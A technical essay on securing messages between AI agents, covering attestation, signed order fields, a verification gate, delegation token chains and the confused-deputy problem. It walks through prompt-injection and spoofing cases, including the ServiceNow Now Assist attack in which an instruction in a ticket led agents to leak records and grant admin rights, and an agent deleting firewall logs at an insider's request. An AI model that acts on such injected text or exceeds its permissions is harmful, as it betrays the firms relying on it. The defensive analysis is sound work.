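An intruder could also replace the planner's program with one that uses the planner's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to "perform cryptographic attestation", meaning they prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. In a common method, a security chip in the machine computes a hash of the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The signing service compares the hash with an approved value and refuses to sign for the program if the two differ.

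Attestation would expose the replaced program, but not the hijacked planner in the previous example. Injected text changes what the model reads but not the code, so the hash still matches. Attestation also covers only what the chip can measure. If the planner gets its answers from a model on another company's servers, the firm can attest its own software but has to trust the model.

### What counts as one agent

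A firm can give each agent a separate key only if it can count its agents. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model together with a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that runs the loop of planning and acting, and the scaffold gives the model tools and memory. Any of the three can change while the agent's name stays the same.

Changing the model is probably the most common case. When the firm moves the planner to a new model, the planner's key remains valid, although the new model may respond quite differently to the same email. Prakash (2026) points out in *LDP* that A2A and MCP identify agents by name, description and skills, but not by model. His proposed protocol gives each agent an identity card that includes the model family. The card helps an honest operator keep track, but it doesn't prove which model is running. A firm could also record the model version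 in its registry and require fresh approval when it changes, though a provider may update a hosted model without telling anyone.

Large systems often run many copies of one agent. If twenty copies of the planner share a key, the log cannot show which copy sent an order, and one compromised copy forces the firm to revoke the key for all twenty. It is better to give each copy its own key and all of them a common role, so that the payments agent checks the role and the log records which copy sent the order. The spending limit then has to apply to the role as a whole, because a limit of $20,000 a day for each copy would allow $400,000 a day for all twenty.

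Giving sub-agents their own keys is harder, because a program creates them while it works. The planner might start five of them to check five invoices and shut them down a minute later. If they sign with the planner's key, a mistake by any of them looks like the planner's. If each gets a new key, something has to register it within seconds. If the planner can do that alone, a hijacked planner can create any number of identities. The joint guidance warns that operators can't always see when agents start sub-agents. A periodic check of the registry would miss most sub-agents that run for only a minute.

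As a workable compromise, the issuing service can give each sub-agent a short-lived key under a name that includes its parent, assign it a narrower role, and count its spending against the parent's limit. Receivers further along may also need to check the sub-agent's full ancestry. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) observes that DIDs and their accompanying signed credentials cover only a single delegation step, and compares several newer proposals that link the steps. None is yet the accepted standard. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) considers each of the existing tools, including SPIFFE, mature and examines whether they can be combined to govern agents that nobody fully trusts.

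Until a standard settles the matter, a firm could give a separate key to anything it might need to switch off on its own.

### What A2A signs and what it leaves unsigned

A2A's own signatures cover only the agent card. To sign a card, the publisher leaves out the signature field and puts the other contents into a standard order and layout, so that both sides compute the signature over the same bytes. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. The check fails if an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the network address, which Ghumare calls shadowing.

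This works only if the client gets the public key from a reliable place. The signature may come with a web address where the client can fetch the key. An attacker who forges the whole card can sign it with a new key and give an address that leads to that key, and the signature will verify. *A2ABreak* lists the way A2A establishes trust in signing keys as one of eleven vulnerabilities. It proposes signed skill certificates, for which clients would have to take keys from sources they had already configured and ignore any key address in the card.

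Signing was still optional in early November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In the agent framework AG2, developers have to turn on signing on the server and verification on the client separately, according to its *Card Signing* documentation, so a signed card has no benefit for a client that never checks it.

A valid signature also does not make the card's contents true. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid public cards. Two reviewers independently judged one card malicious. Its description included the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tasks, evidently for other agents' models to read. A signature would have confirmed who published that claim but would not have removed it.

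Messages between agents remain unsigned, so a payments agent that gets the planner's order through another agent cannot check that the planner issued it. *A2ABreak* tested the specification assuming that every optional safeguard was on, including card signing, and still found this loss of identity.

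## What a signed message must contain and how the receiver checks it

A signature protects only the bytes that the planner's software sends to the signing service. If those bytes contain only "pay invoice 4417, $1,800, to account X", an attacker can't change the account without invalidating the signature. But the attacker can deliver the same order again later, or to a different payments agent, and the signature will still be valid. The signed text therefore has to include who sent the order, who should carry it out and how long it is valid.

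### The order, field by field

The planner signs the complete order below as one piece at 09:00 on Monday, 5 October 2026. For each field, the last column gives an attack that can succeed if the field is missing.

| Field | Value | Attack if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Planner | Sign with the reader's key and label the order "planner" |
| Intended receiver | Payments agent, head office | Copy the order to a subsidiary's payments agent |
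| Task identifier | 8812 | Move the order to another task |
| Content | Pay invoice 4417, 1,800 US dollars, account X | Change the account, the amount or the currency |
| Time of signing | 09:00 | Pass off an old order as a recent one |
| Expiry | 09:10 | Hold the order back and release it later |
| One-time number | A long random number | Send the order twice within ten minutes |
| Sequence number | 52 | Delete an earlier message unnoticed |
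| Hash of the message it answers | None, because this order starts the exchange | Attach a "yes" to a different question |

The signed text must include the sender's name, even though every signature comes with a key identifier. Otherwise, a payments agent may take the name from an unsigned label. An intruder with the reader agent's key could then sign an order, label it "planner" and get it paid, because the signature is valid for the reader agent's key. If the name is part of the signed text, nobody can change it in transit without invalidating the signature, and the payments agent can compare it with the key's owner in the registry.

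A signed message still needs a receiver field even if it has a one-time number. Suppose a subsidiary has its own bank account and its own payments agent, which takes orders from the same planner. Without a receiver field, an attacker could copy the order to the subsidiary's agent, which would accept it because it hasn't seen the number before, and pay the supplier a second time.

The task identifier matters most for messages that don't say what they refer to. An attacker gains little by moving "pay invoice 4417" to another task, but could move "go ahead with the payment" to a task about an $18,000 invoice.

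An expiry time stops an attack that the one-time number can't. The attacker holds an order back, the planner sees no payment and issues a replacement with a new number, and then the attacker releases the original. The payments agent has two genuine orders with different numbers and pays both. If the first order expires at 09:10 and the planner waits until then before replacing it, only the replacement is still valid. The payments agent can also use the time of signing to set its own limit on an order's age, in case a faulty planner issues orders that are valid for a year.

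The hash links a reply to the message it answers. Suppose the payments agent sends the planner two questions within one task, whether to pay $1,800 now and whether to pay another $18,000 in advance. The planner signs "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and an attacker swaps the answers. Both signatures are still valid, but if each answer includes a hash of its question, the payments agent can see that the answers don't match the questions.

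A protocol can leave out some of these fields if its messages have a different purpose. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed token that records a person's approval and travels with the task from agent to agent. The token works only in one session and expires after 24 hours by default, but the receiver doesn't check whether it has been used before, so someone who copies it can reuse it in that session until it expires. Skipping this check is reasonable for a token that agents must show many times, but not for a payment order, which should work only once.

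### Turning the same order into the same bytes

The planner's program might write part of the order as `{"invoice": 4417, "amount": 1800.0}`, while the payments agent's program writes `{"amount":1800,"invoice":4417}`. The content is the same, but the bytes differ, so a signature over one fails for the other. The two programs need a canonical form, a set of rules that always turns the same content into the same bytes. Dalugoda uses RFC 8785, a standard for JSON (the text format in this example) that specifies the order of the fields, the spacing and how to write numbers.

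Rules for the canonical form that are too strict cause valid orders to fail and leave suppliers unpaid, but rules that are too loose are worse. If the canonical form dropped all unrecognised fields, and "currency" was one of them, an attacker could change dollars to pounds and the signature would still be valid.

The planner can avoid much of this by sending the exact bytes it signed. The payments agent checks the signature against those bytes before interpreting them, so the two programs don't have to agree on spacing. This works only if every queue and proxy on the way passes the bytes on unchanged. Two programs can still interpret the same bytes differently. If an order names two accounts, one program may read the first and another the second, so the receiver should reject any order with a repeated field.

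### HTTP Message Signatures

Backman, Richer and Sporny, in *RFC 9421*, define a standard way to sign web requests, called HTTP Message Signatures. A2A can send orders as web requests, so developers could use it there. They have to solve the canonical form problem in a harder setting, because proxies may legitimately reorder a request's headers, combine them or add new ones. The signer therefore chooses which parts of the request to sign and writes each on its own line in a fixed format. For the planner's order, the text to be signed might be:

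```
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:...:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest");created=1791190800;expires=1791191400;
  nonce="r8Kq2vT1";keyid="P-7"
```

(The last entry is a single line, broken here to fit.) The receiver rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The standard has places for the times, the one-time number and the key identifier, and the web address can identify the receiver. The sequence number, the task and the payment details go in the body of the request.

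The signature covers the content digest, which is a hash of the body, rather than the body itself. If a receiver checks the signature but doesn't recompute the hash, an attacker can replace the body, leave the old digest in place, and still have the message accepted. Backman and colleagues warn about this mistake. They also warn that an attacker can change any unsigned header. If an unsigned header determined whether a payment went to the test bank or the real one, the attacker could turn a test payment into a real one.

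The standard lets the signer of a reply include parts of the original request, such as its path and content digest. These parts serve the same purpose as the hash field in the order above. The requester must keep the original request to check the reply.

HTTP Message Signatures fit a queue less well, because the signature is in the headers of a web request and a queue that stores only the body would discard it. AWS recommends putting the signature in an attribute that the queue stores alongside the message. For the accounts department, signing the order itself is probably simpler, because the same signature then works on the network, in the queue and in the log.

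### Checks before the model reads anything

The payments agent needs a verification gate, which is ordinary code that checks each message before the model sees it. The gate carries out these steps in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Check the format. The order must have a signature and all nine fields, each exactly once. If it doesn't, reject it and log the reason, without trying to repair it.
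2. Look up the key in the registry. It must be valid today and belong to the sender named in the order. If it isn't or doesn't, reject the order and alert the security staff.
3. Put the order into canonical form and check the signature, using the algorithm that the registry lists for this key. If the check fails, reject the order, raise an alert and ask the planner to send it again.
4. Check that the order names this payments agent as its receiver. If it names another, reject it and log it as misdirected.
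5. Check the times, allowing perhaps a minute for clocks that disagree. If the order has expired, reject it and tell the planner, which can issue a new one.
6. Look up the one-time number and store it if it is new. If the gate has seen it before, don't pay again. Return the result of the first payment and log the repeat.
7. Check the sequence number. If it skips ahead, hold the order and ask the planner for the missing messages. If another order has already used it, reject this one and raise an alert.
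8. Check that the task is open and that the hash, if there is one, matches a message that this agent sent. If not, reject the order.

If every step succeeds, the gate still has to check whether the planner has permission to order this payment. If it does, the gate passes only the signed fields of the order to the model.

The gate must check signatures before it stores one-time numbers. Otherwise, an attacker who could read the planner's order could send a fake with the same number first. The gate would reject the fake but then treat the genuine order as a repeat. For this reason, steps 1 to 5 produce only log entries and alerts.

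Step 6 has to look up and store the number as a single operation. Otherwise, two copies of an order that arrive at the same instant could both pass. If the firm runs several copies of the payments agent, they must share one list of numbers. If there is a crash, the gate may have stored the number even though the payment didn't go through. If the bank rejects repeated references, the payments agent should send the one-time number as the reference so that it can retry safely. The gate can delete each number shortly after the order expires. Without an expiry time, it would have to keep every number forever.

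The gate should drop an order that fails, not pass it on with a warning. A model might ignore the warning, and an attacker can write "this message has been verified" in the text of an order. Dalugoda requires immediate rejection if any of the protocol's seven steps fails, and Backman and colleagues treat any failed step as a failed signature. They also advise testing the gate with invalid signatures. A developer may turn checking off while fixing a fault and forget to turn it back on, and nobody will notice as long as only genuine orders arrive.

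### Altered, forged and replayed orders at the gate

If an attacker in the queue replaces account X with account Y, the canonical bytes change, the signature no longer matches, and the gate rejects the order at step 3.

An attacker who steals the reader's key could use it to sign an order in the planner's name. That order fails at step 2 if it names the reader's key, and at step 3 if it names the planner's key. If the attacker instead names the reader as the sender, the order passes both steps but fails the permissions check.

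If someone replays Monday's order on Thursday, it fails at step 5 because it expired at 09:10 on Monday. A replay at 09:03 on Monday passes step 5 but fails at step 6.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signature checks on the plans that an orchestrating agent hands to worker agents. The system it describes stops before calling any worker if the plan's signature is invalid. In 832 checks, it accepted 654 plans and rejected 178, including all 171 tampered plans. The original system used a MAC with a shared key. The researchers later re-signed the stored plans with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, giving each orchestrator its own key, and every verdict was the same. They also changed single bytes 900 times and signed with another agent's key 600 times, and verification failed in all 1,500 cases.

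The mathematics predicts this, so the results mainly confirm that the researchers' code was correct. They don't cover replayed or missing messages, which the gate can detect only if it remembers what it has already received. I expect most real failures to come from handling those messages or from the canonical form, rather than from the signature scheme.

### Noticing a message that never arrives

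The receiver can use sequence numbers to detect missing messages, which signatures can't reveal. The planner keeps a separate count for each receiver, because with a single count every receiver would see a gap whenever the planner wrote to another receiver.

In the earlier example of the deleted cancellation, suppose the order to pay on Friday is message 52 and the cancellation is message 53. When message 54 arrives on Thursday, the gate detects the gap and requests message 53. It should also suspend pending payments, because the missing message might be a cancellation.

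However, if the planner sends nothing else before Friday, the payments agent won't see a gap, so it has to ask for the order's current status before it pays. It sends the planner a new random number, and the planner returns a signed reply that contains the number and the status. An attacker can't use an old reply, because it would contain the wrong number. HTTP Message Signatures support this with a header that requests a new signature over a number the receiver has chosen. If the attacker blocks the reply, the payments agent doesn't pay, and the worst result is a late payment.

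Sequence numbers can also reveal a stolen key. A thief who signs orders as the planner has to number each one, and the planner will soon use the same number for a genuine message. The gate raises an alert when it receives two valid messages with the same number. It may already have paid the thief's order by then, but the firm learns about the theft within hours rather than at the end of the quarter.

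### Why the model can't do this job

Telling the payments agent's model to be suspicious of unusual orders can't replace the gate, because a forged order can be identical to a genuine one apart from the signature. The model also can't reliably compute a signature check itself. It could call a tool to do so, but it would have to read the order first, and the order might contain text that leads it to skip the check.

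*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that identified its owner by display name. The agent at first refused an attacker's request, saying that such requests should come from its owner, Chris. The attacker then changed their display name to "Chris" and contacted the agent in a separate channel, where it accepted the name and began to act on privileged requests, such as shutting down the system. This single case study doesn't show how often agents make the mistake. The agent applied the right rule and failed only because it had no way to check who Chris was.

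Orchestrating agents have a similar problem when they choose which agents to work with. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) notes that routing and orchestration systems accept agents' published descriptions without checking them, and that forged agent cards can still change which agent these systems select.

### Where mutual TLS stops

If the planner connects directly to the payments agent, mutual TLS stops an outsider from altering or forging the order. But as Backman and colleagues point out, TLS gives these guarantees only for one connection, so it doesn't protect an order waiting in a queue. The signature stays with the order, so the payments agent can check it after any number of stops.

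| | Mutual TLS | Signed message |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | One connection | One message, wherever it goes |
| In a queue | No protection | The receiver can still detect changes |
| Keeps the order secret | Yes, between the two ends | No |
| Old order sent over a new connection | Not detected | Detected, if the receiver checks the one-time number |
| Proof for an auditor | Who connected, at most | What the key holder signed |

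AWS says TLS and the usual login checks are typically enough when agents in the same trust zone communicate directly. It recommends signing when a message passes through an intermediary, or when the receiver needs proof of which agent sent it. A payment order arguably needs that proof even on a direct connection, because the firm may have to explain the payment a year later. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* defines five levels of maturity, with relying on transport encryption alone at the lowest level and signing messages that cross trust boundaries or queues at the third.

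The way TLS sets up its keys explains the table's last row and why mutual TLS can't provide the non-repudiation that the joint guidance expects. One end of a TLS connection picks a secret number x, the other picks y, and they exchange the public values g^x and g^y. Both can then compute the same secret, g^(xy), and derive from it the keys that protect everything they send afterwards. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the server's certificate key signs a transcript of this opening exchange. In mutual TLS, the client's certificate key also signs a transcript of the exchange.

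The order is sent after the connection opens, and no certificate key signs it, so an auditor could at most establish that the planner's key was used to open a connection. Both ends already computed the same session keys in the 1999 version of TLS, which *Inductive Analysis of the Internet Protocol TLS* (2019) models. As a result, neither end can prove to a third party what the other sent, according to *PDFS* (2018), which also notes that TLS was not designed for non-repudiation.

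Proof of this kind is possible if a third party takes part in the connection as a notary. *VET Your Agent* (2025) measured how long this takes for calls to commercial language models. Setting up a session of six messages took about 9.8 seconds with a simple design and about 1.5 seconds with an improved one. The delay may be worthwhile when the other party won't sign its messages. Using a notary makes no sense between two agents in the same firm, since the planner can sign its orders.

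The six agencies may have meant only that the receiver knows which certificate the caller used and can log it. That is useful within a firm, but it isn't non-repudiation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* correctly assigns authentication and encryption to mutual TLS, and non-repudiation to signed messages.

Elsewhere in the same document, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signing for authorised commands and instructions, and integrity checks for task definitions and constraints, neither of which mutual TLS provides. An appendix lists checking messages for integrity and freshness "before use" among the steps to complete before an organisation introduces agents. The guidance doesn't specify which fields to sign or how to check freshness. Of the fields above, the receiver can use the times, the one-time number and the sequence number to check freshness.

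A firm that signs its messages still needs TLS to keep them secret. According to Backman and colleagues, TLS also makes replay harder because it keeps attackers from capturing signed messages. Neither signing nor TLS shows that an order is justified. In an example from *PCM* (2026), an agent requests a $120 refund after a prompt injection, and every check on the sender's identity succeeds.

### What signing costs

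Signing takes almost no time compared with running a language model. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about 102 microseconds to sign a message with ECDSA, another common signature scheme, and about 89 microseconds to check it. *MemLineage* (2026) measured 81 microseconds to check an Ed25519 signature. In *AIP* (2026), an orchestrating agent handed a task to a specialist agent, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their model calls averaged 1,020 and 1,727 milliseconds, and the signed tokens accounted for less than 0.13% of the total time. That test had only ten runs, but the gap is so large that more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

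Messages take longer to check and grow larger when they carry the signed history of everything that led to them. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), checking such a history took about 4.2 milliseconds, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of signed steps. The history grew from 8.1 KiB for one step to 49.4 KiB for twenty. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* tested a complete workflow with A2A, a tool server and a local model. Signing and checking added 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%, to the workflow's running time. The model alone took 681 milliseconds.

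These measurements don't include a network call to a separate signing service, which keeps the key away from the agent. That call would probably add several milliseconds, which is still very little compared with a model call. Asking a second language model to judge each message would take far longer. *Authenticated Workflows* reports 150 to 500 milliseconds for such checks. They examine the meaning of a message and can't replace a signature.

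The larger burden is maintaining the registry, the shared list of one-time numbers and the rules for canonical form. A mistake in any of them can stop genuine payments. None of the studies measured this engineering work.

### How many agents sign their messages

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests, a finding Dalugoda cites. ChatGPT Agent uses HTTP Message Signatures to sign the web requests it sends to outside sites, so a website can confirm that a visitor really is ChatGPT Agent. These requests are not instructions from one agent to another, and the published findings include no figure for signed messages between agents.

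They do show that only six of the 30 products, all of them platforms for businesses, supported A2A, the standard channel for such messages. Twenty supported MCP for connecting to tools. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and only four developers sent substantive comments. They also excluded systems that companies build for their own use, like the one in the accounts department, so a firm could be signing every message between its agents without appearing in the index.

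The index covers the state of things on 31 December 2025, before the first stable version of A2A and the joint guidance. It supports the claim that few leading agent products signed their web requests at that time. It is not known how many firms now sign the messages between their own agents.

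## Genuine messages and authorised messages

Suppose the email reader signs a payment order with its own key and in its own name. The order passes the verification gate's checks on the signature, receiver, times and one-time number. The payments agent should still refuse to pay, because the firm never allowed the reader to order payments.

A valid signature shows who sent an order, but not whether the sender may give it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorisation, which determines what that identity may do.

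In the accounts department, the second check can be a single rule that uses the roles in the registry and allows only the planner to order supplier payments. But somebody has to write that rule. *Delegation Without Trust* examined the default behaviour of three agent frameworks by running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of AutoGen and CrewAI. None of them stopped a hijacked agent from using tools outside its task, and all three leave that to the developer. VotalAI employees wrote the paper, and the company sells software to fill this gap, but the paper cites an independent audit that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

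### Hardy's compiler

Confusing identity with authority was a problem in software long before there were AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The staff gave the compiler permission to write any file in SYSX so that it could update the statistics.

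Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and nobody had stolen a password. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for SYSX, and "had no way to keep them apart". It was supposed to use the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not specify this to the operating system. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

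Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give their holder permission to use it. Under that system, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file unless the user already had one.

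### The payments agent as a deputy

The payments agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The firm gives it power over the bank account, but other agents give it orders. If it pays on any validly signed order, every agent with a key can use the firm's bank credentials.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case. A user allows an orchestrating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave it read-only permission. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service carries out the order. The service can identify the agent that called it, but can't detect that the user never authorised a payment, because the orchestrator didn't pass on that limit.

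Surapani and colleagues see three differences between AI agents and the older kind of confused deputy. With agents, a language model chooses the action, several people and programs share the authority, and the attacker's request can arrive as text in an email. The first difference probably makes agents harder to repair, because a model may follow the email's instructions in one run and ignore them in the next. Tymshare's compiler would have made the same mistake every time, so a programmer could reproduce it.

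In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker misuses a trusted agent to approve payments. The firm checked the agent's permissions only when it installed the agent, and the attacker could exploit them with carefully worded requests alone. Every log entry under the agent's name is accurate, so an auditor looking for unknown accounts or failed logins would find nothing. The agencies therefore expect such logs to delay detection. To expose the attack, the log would also have to record who asked for each payment and what entitled them to ask.

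In another of the agencies' scenarios, the deputy is an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to patch all the firm's devices and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent has permission to delete the logs and does so, destroying the evidence.

The agencies recommend that a central policy service check authorisation for every request while the system is running. They would also allow agents to pass on authority without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and someone records the chain of grants.

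### The ServiceNow case

In 2025, the security company AppOmni found a confused deputy in Now Assist, a commercial platform from ServiceNow. ServiceNow sells software that firms use to run their IT support, and Now Assist adds AI agents that can find one another and share tasks. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research for such software, tested whether a user with very few rights could direct those agents.

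He created a user who could open support tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he opened a ticket and wrote an instruction in its description field. Any agent reading the ticket was to copy into it the description of another ticket, which the user could not read. An agent that couldn't do this was to look for others that could.

An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent's only job was to read and summarise tickets, so it brought in the record management agent, which could read, create and update records. The record management agent copied the confidential text into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

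The attack worked because Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction. Here that was the administrator, although the instruction came from the person who wrote the ticket. Signing the messages between the two agents would not have stopped the attack, since both agents were genuine and each did what the platform allowed. But if the administrator's request had given the agents permission only to read this ticket and set its category, the second agent could not have opened the other ticket, whatever the description said.

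ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated the documentation. Costello agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), but those defaults are the problem. Both available language models supported discovery, agents in the same channel automatically joined one team, and each agent became discoverable once published. Costello writes that users often don't realise their agents are grouped in this way.

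Costello recommends that a person approve each action by a tool that can change records or send email, and that firms keep powerful agents and harmless ones in separate teams. On 19 November, AppOmni launched a product to block such attacks (AppOmni, 2025), and Costello's article promotes it. The article covers his own tests and reports no attack on a customer, so it is good evidence that the defaults allowed the attack, but not that anyone else had used it.

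### A chain from the manager to the payment

A delegation token is a signed statement that one party may act for another within stated limits. A chain of these tokens lets the payments agent trace an order back to a person who had the right to approve it.

Suppose the finance manager signs a token early on Monday, 5 October. It allows the planner to order payments totalling up to $5,000 to accounts X and Z until Friday at 17:00. At 09:00 the planner signs a second token, allowing the payments agent to pay up to $1,800 to account X until 09:10. The planner sends both tokens with the order. The last column of the table shows a second token that a hijacked planner might sign instead.

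| | Manager's token | Planner's token, accepted | Planner's token, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to | Planner | Payments agent | Payments agent |
| Highest amount | $5,000 | $1,800 | $6,000 |
| Accounts | X and Z | X | X |
| Expiry | Friday, 17:00 | Monday, 09:10 | Monday, 09:10 |

Each token may only narrow the limits of the one before. If token i allows an amount up to aᵢ, to a set of accounts Pᵢ, until time eᵢ, then the next token must satisfy

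aᵢ₊₁ ≤ aᵢ, Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ and eᵢ₊₁ ≤ eᵢ.

The gate checks every token in the chain, and then the payment:

1. The manager's signature is valid, and the registry lists the manager as someone who may approve supplier payments.
2. The planner signed the second token, and the manager's token names the planner as its holder.
3. The second token stays within the limits of the first.
4. Nobody has revoked either token, and neither has expired.
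5. The payment itself is within the limits of the second token.

A payment of $1,800 to account X at 09:03 passes with the accepted token because the amount is within both limits, X is one of the manager's two accounts, and Monday at 09:10 is before Friday at 17:00.

The $6,000 token fails at step 3 even for a payment of only $1,800, although the planner's signature on it is valid. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for such tokens, treats any attempt to widen authority as a malformed request. If the gate compared the payment only with the last token, a hijacked planner could write itself a higher limit and have $5,900 paid, $900 more than the manager allowed.

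The email reader can copy the manager's token and sign a second one itself, but step 2 then fails because the manager named the planner. *AgentCap* also lets a firm set rules about which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a chain may grow. For example, the accounts department could rule that an email reader can never receive authority to pay, even if the planner tries to pass it on.

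The five steps can miss overspending that is spread across several tokens. If the planner signs three tokens for $1,800 each, every one is within the manager's $5,000 limit, but together they come to $5,400. The gate therefore has to keep a running total for the manager's token and refuse the third payment. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), standard OAuth grants don't make authorisation depend on what an agent has already done.

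Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may still be valid after its task is finished. When the payments agent has paid the invoice at 09:03, the planner's token still has seven minutes left, so it should also be limited to one payment.

If the manager withdraws the first token on Wednesday, everything that depends on it should stop working too. *AgentCap* requires the receiver to check every token in the chain for revocation each time, without relying on earlier results.

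The planner can narrow a token without asking the manager, using a MAC instead of a signature. In tokens called macaroons, the issuer computes a first tag T₀ = MAC(k, token) with a secret key k. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction r by computing T₁ = MAC(T₀, r) and passing on T₁ in place of T₀. The next holder can add more restrictions but can't remove r, because that would require recovering T₀ from T₁. *CAPMAS* (2026) builds its delegation between agents on macaroons for this reason. Like any MAC, a macaroon can't prove to an outside auditor who approved a payment.

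*Delegation Without Trust* presents a broker of this kind, written in about 160 lines of code, that stands between agents and their tools and checks a narrowed token before each action. It was tested on 2,000 simulated delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed on one broad credential, a compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could carry out 1.5 on average. That low average largely follows from the set-up, because the broker allows exactly what the token lists and the simulated tasks were small. No language model took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether real tasks would still work under such tight limits. The broker added little delay, about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

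The broker checks each tool call, and the accounts department should likewise check each call at the bank. If only the gate checks the tokens, the payments agent's model could still change the amount after reading the order.

### Two ways to record a person's approval

A chain can record who passed a task to whom without limiting what any of them may do. *Bounded Agents* makes this criticism of OAuth token exchange, a standard for swapping a token for a new one when one program acts for another. The new token can list every party that has handled the request, but the standard doesn't compute and enforce a narrower permission at each step.

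The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP), by Dalugoda, is designed as a record. Its token identifies the person who gave approval and describes the task in ordinary language. It can also list the approved tools and set a maximum number of handovers. Each agent that takes on the task adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on each entry covers the original approval and all earlier entries, so removing or changing an entry invalidates every entry after it.

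HDP does not compare what an agent does with what the person approved, and Dalugoda leaves that comparison to the application. If the manager approves "pay this week's supplier invoices" and the planner orders a payment for a holiday, the token still verifies. Dalugoda also acknowledges that an injected instruction could lead a genuine agent to write a false summary, which the protocol can't detect.

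Version 0.1 has a more serious weakness, because the issuer's key signs every entry. Dalugoda says that an entry therefore proves only that the issuer recorded it, not that the named agent wrote it. Developers must also either give the agents the issuer's key, which lets any of them forge the manager's approval, or have the agents contact the issuer at every handover. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

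South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, a login standard that many websites use. Their design has three tokens. The first identifies the user and comes from an OpenID Provider, the service that handles the login. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do.

The two designs differ most in how an approval ends. HDP has no way to revoke a single token. If the manager approves a task at 09:00 on Monday and discovers a fraud at 09:30, the token may remain valid until 09:00 on Tuesday, when its default 24 hours run out. In return, a receiver can check the token offline with only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock. South and colleagues say that the delegation token should set conditions such as an expiry time or an address where receivers can check for revocation.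 With such an address, the manager could cancel the approval at 09:30, but a token with only an expiry time would remain valid until it expired, as in HDP.

| | HDP, version 0.1 | South and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the approval | The issuer | The user |
| What a receiver needs | The issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time | A provider that can verify the tokens |
| Ending an approval early | No means of revoking a single token | Possible if the token gives a revocation address |
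| Limits on the agent | Recorded, for the application to enforce | Turned into access rules for the service to enforce |

For payments, being able to cancel is worth the extra connection. Dalugoda suggests lifetimes of minutes for sensitive uses, which would reduce the difference, but someone would then have to approve tasks far more often. South and colleagues acknowledge that a central provider in their design could see which services each agent uses and build a detailed picture of its owner's activities.

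South and colleagues also address a difficulty that the example of the manager's token skipped, which is that managers tend to say "pay this week's invoices" rather than "$5,000, accounts X and Z, until Friday". They propose that a language model turn such an instruction into precise access rules, which the person then reviews. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent would reply with its own reading of the limits, for the user or the first agent to approve. The first agent's approval would be worth little if an attacker had hijacked that agent. South and colleagues accept that prompt injection could produce rules wider than the user intended, and that a person may overlook the error. They leave testing how well the model translates instructions into rules to later work.

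### Would least privilege be enough?

One objection to these measures is that if every agent had only the permissions its job requires, a principle known as least privilege, a confused agent could do little harm and nobody would need to trace its orders back to a person. Some evidence supports this. The procurement agent had far too much access, and Costello mostly advises ServiceNow's customers to reduce what their agents can do. South and colleagues themselves regard strict limits on resources as the foundation, because those limits hold even when an attacker has tricked the model.

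Hardy's compiler shows why least privilege isn't enough. The compiler had permission to write anywhere in SYSX, and least privilege would have limited it to the statistics file. That would have saved the billing records. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten it, using a permission it needed. Hardy warns readers who want to solve the problem without capabilities that the statistics file needs protection too.

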